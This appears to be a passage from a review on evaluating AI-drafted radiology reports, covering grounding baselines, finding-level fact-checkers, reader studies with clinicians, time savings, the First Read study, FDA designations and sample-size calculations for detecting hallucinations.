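Many findings usually appear in the same place. For example, a model can place a box accurately around an enlarged heart without seeing whether the heart is enlarged. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a baseline that receives the names of the findings in each X-ray and puts each one in its usual location. The paper compares the baseline with several report generators and with its own model, CheXTR, on two X-ray collections with boxes drawn by radiologists.

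"Named" is the share of boxed findings that the report mentions. "Located" is the share of those whose predicted region contains the centre of the radiologist's box.

| | MS-CXR: named | MS-CXR: located | VinDr-CXR: named | VinDr-CXR: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual location | 100% (given) | 93.6% | 100% (given) | 65.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 71.3% | 91.0% | 31.2% | 86.5% |
| CheXOne | 66.0% | 94.4% | 31.5% | 79.3% |
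| CheXTR | 79.8% | 100% | 38.7% | 96.3% |

On MS-CXR, a baseline that guesses the usual location for each finding was right about as often as MAIRA-2's boxes, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model found anything in the image. VinDr-CXR is a better test because the models clearly beat the baseline. However, that result covers only the findings the models named, which were about a third of the total and may have been the easy ones.

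CheXTR's scores are high partly because it marks whole anatomical areas, such as the base of a lung, and a large region is more likely to contain the centre of a box. On a stricter score based on IoU, it only narrowly beat the next-best model on VinDr-CXR, 0.126 to 0.124.

### From a correct box to a true statement

Even when the model places a box by reading the image, the description that comes with it may be wrong. If the draft mistakes a partly collapsed area at the base of the right lung for pneumonia, or gets the severity wrong, the box can still have an IoU of 1. The box helps a radiologist find the place quickly, but the radiologist still has to decide what is there.

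Negative statements have no region to mark. In PadChest-GR, 41% of the test sentences need no box, mostly because they rule something out or describe normal anatomy. In *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025) count how often a model correctly draws no box for such sentences. Their model, MedGrounder, did so about 90% of the time and MAIRA-2 91%, while older models that always draw one box scored 0%. But a model can do this by reading the sentence alone, and leaving "no pneumothorax" without a box counts as correct even if the patient has a pneumothorax.

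Sentences that need no boxes also raise overall scores. MedGrounder got the full set of boxes right for 62% of the sentences in PadChest-GR, with an IoU of at least 0.5 for each box and no extra boxes. An early version that drew almost no boxes still scored 41%. The finished model scored about 25% on sentences that needed several boxes.

Another problem is that many systems add the boxes after the text. MedGrounder can mark up any finished report, including one by a radiologist, so its boxes can't show what the author relied on. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to insert boxes into finished reasoning without changing its wording. A reader could easily think the model had inspected each region before reaching its conclusion. MAIRA-2 also writes each sentence before its boxes,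 and might base the sentence on the clinical history or on what reports usually contain.

An evaluator could test whether the model needed the marked region of the image to describe a finding by covering that region and generating the report again. If the new report still describes the finding, the model probably didn't need the region.

AR-RRG, the system from Zhang and colleagues that retrieves text by region, detects its regions before it writes the report. CheXTR also starts with regions. It predicts a set of findings, each with a name and a region, and then a template or a small language model turns the set into sentences. With the template, every abnormal finding in the report comes from a prediction that a radiologist can inspect. But the name can still be wrong, and CheXTR's names had an F1 of only 0.49 against the findings in the reference reports.

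### Judging each finding as true or false

Since a box can't settle whether a statement is true, some checkers judge that directly. They need no reference report once they are trained, so a hospital could run them on new patients. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained one on planted errors. They took true findings from radiologists' reports, with their locations, and made false versions in three ways:

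- **Reversal.** "Oedema" becomes "no oedema".
- **Relocation.** The finding stays the same but moves to a place where it occurs in other patients.
- **Substitution.** A finding that the patient doesn't have, such as a lung cyst, replaces the true one.

This produced more than 27 million false findings. The checker learned to decide whether a finding is true of a given X-ray and to predict a box for it. When it checks a draft, a program also converts the location stated in the draft into a box and compares the two boxes.

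In the running example, the checker should reject the right lower lobe pneumonia. For the right-sided effusion, it should predict a box on the left, which wouldn't overlap with the draft's location. It can also check negative statements, which boxes alone can't do. It doesn't check severity, and Mahmood and colleagues leave omissions to future work.

On planted errors, the checker was right 90% to 94% of the time. But false findings far outnumber true ones in this data. If the test sets have the same mix as the full collections, a checker that rejected everything would also score well:

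| Collection | Checker's accuracy | Rejecting every finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome (gold) | 92% | 85% |
| MS-CXR | 94% | 92% |
| ChestX-ray8 | 92% | 87% |
| VinDr-CXR | 90% | 73% |

### What the 0.997 measures

Mahmood and colleagues also ran the checker on reports from seven generators, including MAIRA-2, so the errors in this test were the models' own. They gave each report an error score that combines the true-or-false decisions with the overlap of the boxes. They compared the average score with the average calculated from the known findings and locations. For MAIRA-2 on MS-CXR, the average was 0.423 with the checker and 0.425 with the known answers.

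Seven generators and four collections give 28 such pairs. Their concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two values in every pair are identical, is 0.997. Calculating it from the published averages gives the same figure, and the coefficient is about 0.97 or higher within each collection. The checker therefore seems good at estimating how error-prone a generator is overall.

The average doesn't show whether the checker flags the right sentences. If it accepts one invented finding and rejects one true finding in the same draft, the two mistakes can cancel out, even though both would mislead a doctor who relied on the checker. Its accuracy on individual findings was measured only on planted errors, and a model's own errors may be harder to spot because they tend to be plausible for the image.

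### A checker that never sees the X-ray

Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, tested a checker sentence by sentence on a model's own errors. They had MAIRA-2 write reports and used software to label each sentence as correct if the reference report entailed it. The labels are noisy, since the software is 80% accurate on its own test set. The checker learned to predict these labels from the clinical information and the draft up to that point, without the image.

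Given one correct and one incorrect sentence, the larger of two versions of the text-only checker scored the correct one higher 84% of the time, compared with 82% for ReXTrust, a checker that uses MAIRA-2's internal activations. The text-only checker probably does so well because it learns which kinds of statement MAIRA-2 tends to get wrong. It might therefore give the pneumonia sentence in the running example a low score, but it would give that sentence the same score if the patient did have pneumonia.

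Some of what it learned carried over to another generator, CheXagent, where it scored 75%, while ReXTrust fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Discarding the 10% of MAIRA-2's reports with the lowest average scores from the smaller version raised the CheXbert F1 of the rest from 0.329 to 0.344, a small practical benefit.

This result is a baseline for checkers that do use the image. *CogRad* (2026) describes a system that scores each sentence of its draft against evidence from the X-ray and rewrites the report up to twice if a score is too low. HalluciGuard-Eye uses image alignment to choose between its drafts. For both systems, a high score on their own check is not independent evidence that the report is true. A separate test would need sentences that specialists have compared with the scans, and a text-only checker to show how much the image adds.

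## Testing drafts with clinicians

Before anyone acts on a draft, a radiologist edits and signs it. Errors in the draft matter to the patient only if they remain in the signed report, and metrics and automatic checkers don't measure whether they do. In a reader study, clinicians report on scans with and without drafts, and researchers time them and compare the signed reports.

In the running example, the draft puts the effusion on the wrong side and adds a pneumonia. A radiologist might correct the side but leave the pneumonia in. If they would not have reported pneumonia without the draft, the draft has made the signed report worse. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions automation bias.

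Better drafts don't guarantee better signed reports. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a serious hallucination and radiologists catch 90% of them. Then 1% of signed reports contain one. If a new model halves the rate in drafts to 5%, but radiologists come to trust it and catch only 70%, the rate in signed reports rises to 1.5%.

### Crossover, randomised and before-and-after designs

In a crossover study, every clinician reads the same cases twice, once with drafts and once without. Each reader is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between readers cancel out. Half the readers should start with drafts and half without, and several weeks should pass between the sessions so that readers forget the cases.

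*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* describes a study that followed only part of this plan. Six radiologists read the written findings of 500 brain MRI reports and gave a diagnosis. Six weeks later they did it again with AI-generated impressions. All six worked without AI first, so some of their improvement could have come from practice.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without AI drafts. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients, so both groups had equally difficult cases. But if the groups are small, random assignment can still put the better radiologists in one of them.

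Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, ran a before-and-after study in a US system of 12 hospitals. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before drafts were introduced.

This design shows what happens in ordinary care, but anything else that changed in the meantime can affect the result. Huang and colleagues therefore also followed radiologists who didn't use drafts, and found no clear change in their speed. However, radiologists selected the draft template themselves, so they may have used it more often when the draft looked good.

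### Time saved and time spent editing

Most of the studies found that drafts save time. The table includes two more results. One is from a chest X-ray study covered by the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, whose corresponding author worked for the model's developer. The other is from *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* and covers the more experienced of two neuroradiologists.

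| Study | Cases | Seconds per case without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, X-rays | 11,980 in each period | 189.2 | 159.8 | 16% |
| Bai and colleagues, chest X-rays | 296 | 147.6 | 120.6 | 18% |
| Chest X-ray study in the review | – | 34.2 | 19.8 | 42% |
| Brain MRI impressions | 500 | 61 | 53 | 13% |
| Brain tumour MRI | 30 | 86 | 56 | 35% |

The baselines range from 34 to 189 seconds, so the studies probably timed different parts of the work. Huang and colleagues estimated a saving of 29.4 seconds, with a wide margin of error of 21.5 seconds.

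Companies report similar or larger figures for their own products. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* cites an 18% gain in efficiency for one chest X-ray tool in the company's internal tests. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), from the company itself, reports a 49% reduction in reporting time in a pilot study.

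Radiologists still change most drafts. In Huang and colleagues' study, they made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words in chest X-ray drafts, and at least 16 per 100 in three quarters of those drafts. For other parts of the body, the median was 63. Some of these edits were probably stylistic, since the drafts still saved time.

Drafts can also add work. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies, including a 2024 test of AI-written impressions. Readers spent 18.3 seconds editing each AI impression and changed 12.3 words, compared with 12.2 seconds and 5.7 words for a baseline from radiologists. Other radiologists presumably wrote the baseline impressions, since readers edited those too. If so, the AI's impressions needed more correction than a colleague's, but editing them could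 still be faster than writing from scratch.

The review also gives acceptance rates from a large chest X-ray study. Readers accepted AI reports in 70.5% of 8,580 ratings and radiologists' reports in 73.3%. They marked false findings in 11.3% of ratings for AI reports and 9.7% for radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. Several readers rated the same reports, so the number of independent cases is much smaller than 8,580. A reader who accepted a report in the study might still have edited it before signing it in practice.

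### Errors in the signed reports

Huang and colleagues had radiologists review 800 signed reports without telling them which half had been written with AI drafts. There was no clear difference between the two halves in accuracy or in how often reports contained extraneous statements or omissions.

The hospitals' own corrections show the same result. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones. This is weak evidence of safety, because errors are corrected only if someone notices them. There were also so few corrections that the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the earlier rate.

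In Bai and colleagues' study, five experienced radiologists rated the reports from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 4.12 without drafts to 4.36 with them. But radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, while those without drafts diagnosed it in 36.1% from the same X-rays, a difference of about 48 patients.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made junior radiologists more confident, so that "possible bilateral bronchitis" became "bilateral bronchitis". This is an improvement if the patient has bronchitis, but otherwise the radiologist has dropped a justified doubt. The hospital's final report can't show whether the added confidence was justified, because the senior radiologist who finalised it worked from both junior reports, including the one written with AI. Later CT scans or laboratory results would be a better test.

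The main study also excluded patients with earlier X-rays, so it can't show whether radiologists catch invented comparisons. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many remain after radiologists sign the reports.

Drafts can also contain findings that clinicians have missed. Huang and colleagues used software to search AI-drafted reports on 97,651 X-rays for an unexpected pneumothorax, without alerting anyone. The software flagged 78 X-rays, and the radiologists' final reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56. One patient had a large pneumothorax that a preliminary reading had missed. The emergency department sent the patient home and called them back six hours later.

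But the other 22 flagged X-rays had no pneumothorax according to the final report. The software also missed 9 of the 33 cases it should have flagged, although radiologists had described 8 of those 9 as small, suspected or uncertain.

There is much less evidence for eye care. Only 2 of the 101 studies that Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed were about eye images. In one, experts rated reports that the AI had written on its own. Ophthalmologists did the same when they assessed RetinaVLM and HalluciGuard-Eye. Such ratings can't show whether a busy ophthalmologist would notice an invented haemorrhage in a draft.

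### The First Read study

The largest comparison comes from the company Aidoc, which released results on 30 November 2026 for First Read, its software for drafting radiology reports. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), subspecialist radiologists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which radiologists had used First Read.

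| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-ray** | | |
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| **CT** | | |
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |

That is 20 fewer reports with a significant discrepancy per 1,000 CT scans. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the four groups had about 5,000 cases, the CT difference would be more than five times its standard error and the X-ray difference almost four times.

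More importantly, the published account doesn't explain why some cases were read with First Read and others without, or mention randomisation. If the better radiologists adopted First Read earlier, or radiologists used it mainly for simple scans, reports written with it would have had fewer discrepancies even if the drafts had no effect. Blinding the reviewers doesn't solve this problem, because it only prevents them from favouring one group.

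Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and the account names no journal. The discrepancy rates describe the signed reports and combine invented and missed findings, so they can't show how often First Read's drafts contained hallucinations or how many of these the radiologists removed. Aidoc acknowledges that errors and automation bias are challenges for AI-drafted reports (Hall, 2026, *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*).

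### What US regulators have decided

First Read is an investigational product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared or approved, but it has the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation. The FDA gives this status to technologies that significantly advance the diagnosis of severe diseases and meet an unmet need, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

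The designation gives a company prioritised contact with the FDA while it seeks authorisation, but doesn't allow the company to market the product. Many devices first need 510(k) clearance, for which the company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

At least three report-drafting products received the designation in 2026:

| Product | Announced | Scope |
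|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR (Mosaic Clinical Technologies) | March | Several critical findings on chest X-rays |
| First Read (Aidoc) | June | Four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | November | Draft radiology reports |

Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026) announced the first of these. First Read's designation covers four findings on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, 2026), whereas the product in the November study also drafted CT reports. Harrison.ai notes in its announcement that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Its drafting software was still investigational in late November.

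The FDA has authorised at least one product that writes reports. In August 2026, DeepHealth received 510(k) clearance for a tool that analyses breast ultrasound images and writes a report with findings and impressions, according to Healthcare Dive. Radiologists still make the final assessment. The tool describes suspicious lesions in one organ, which is a much narrower task than writing a full chest X-ray or CT report.

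Software that drafts reports on many kinds of findings is harder to validate than software that flags only one. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes this as a challenge to traditional validation and regulation.

The FDA seems unwilling to rely completely on the radiologist's review, which companies often present as the safeguard. According to AuntMinnie, in April 2026 the agency rejected arguments for exempting some radiology AI from 510(k) review, including a broad claim about users' ability to detect performance problems.

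### How many reports a test needs

Serious hallucinations may be rare in signed reports, so a study needs many cases to show that a change reduces them. Suppose that 2% of reports contain a serious hallucination and researchers want to detect a fall to 1%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), at the usual 5% significance level. The number of reports in each group is approximately

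n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.01, so

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The study therefore needs about 4,600 reports in total. The retrieval tests by Idoko and colleagues and by Wada and colleagues used 100 cases each. With 100 reports in each group, the expected number of serious hallucinations would be two in one group and one in the other. The study's power to detect this difference would be less than 10%. About 40% of the time, the safer system would have at least as many serious hallucinations as the other.

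A hundred cases can be enough to detect a large effect, such as the rise in unsupported findings that Idoko and colleagues found with retrieval. Once a system is fairly safe, the differences that matter are small, and detecting them takes much larger tests.

Researchers can reduce the number of cases they need by drafting every case both with and without retrieval. If retrieval only removes hallucinations, about 800 cases are enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. If it removes the hallucinations from the original 2% of cases but causes new ones in another 1%, they need about 2,350 to detect the same fall.

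Studies with clinicians may need more cases because one radiologist's reports tend to have similar errors. Suppose 23 radiologists in each group write 100 reports each, and the correlation between errors in the same radiologist's reports is only 0.01. By the formula for repeat patients in the second section, each group's 2,300 reports would provide about as much information as 1,150 independent ones, so the study would need twice as many reports.

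These calculations also help explain why Huang and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy while Aidoc did. If Huang and colleagues had only counted reports with significant discrepancies, 400 reports per group would have given them about a 20% chance of detecting the fall Aidoc found for chest X-rays, from 4.8% to 3.3%. Their four-point scale and multiple reviewers probably gave them somewhat more power, but their result is still compatible with a modest improvement or a modest decline.

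### No test of retrieval or grounding on its own

None of these clinician studies isolates the effect of retrieval or grounding. Huang and colleagues' model used the X-ray, one earlier exam and basic clinical information, without retrieving other patients' reports. Bai and colleagues, like Aidoc, compared radiologists who had drafts with radiologists who had none. Even if one of these products used retrieval, that comparison couldn't separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of having a draft.

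To measure the effect of retrieval alone, researchers would have to randomly give radiologists drafts from the same model written with or without retrieved reports. Specialists who didn't know which kind of draft each radiologist had received would then check the signed reports against the scans, counting invented and missed findings separately. The count matters because a false statement can be harder to catch when it is copied from another patient's report, since it is in a radiologist's words.

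To test grounding, a study could give every radiologist the same draft text and add boxes on the image for a random half of the cases. The boxes might help radiologists find errors faster. They might also make a false statement more convincing, since a box around a real shadow can look like evidence for the wrong diagnosis. To show which effect is larger, the study would need to include some drafts with known errors.
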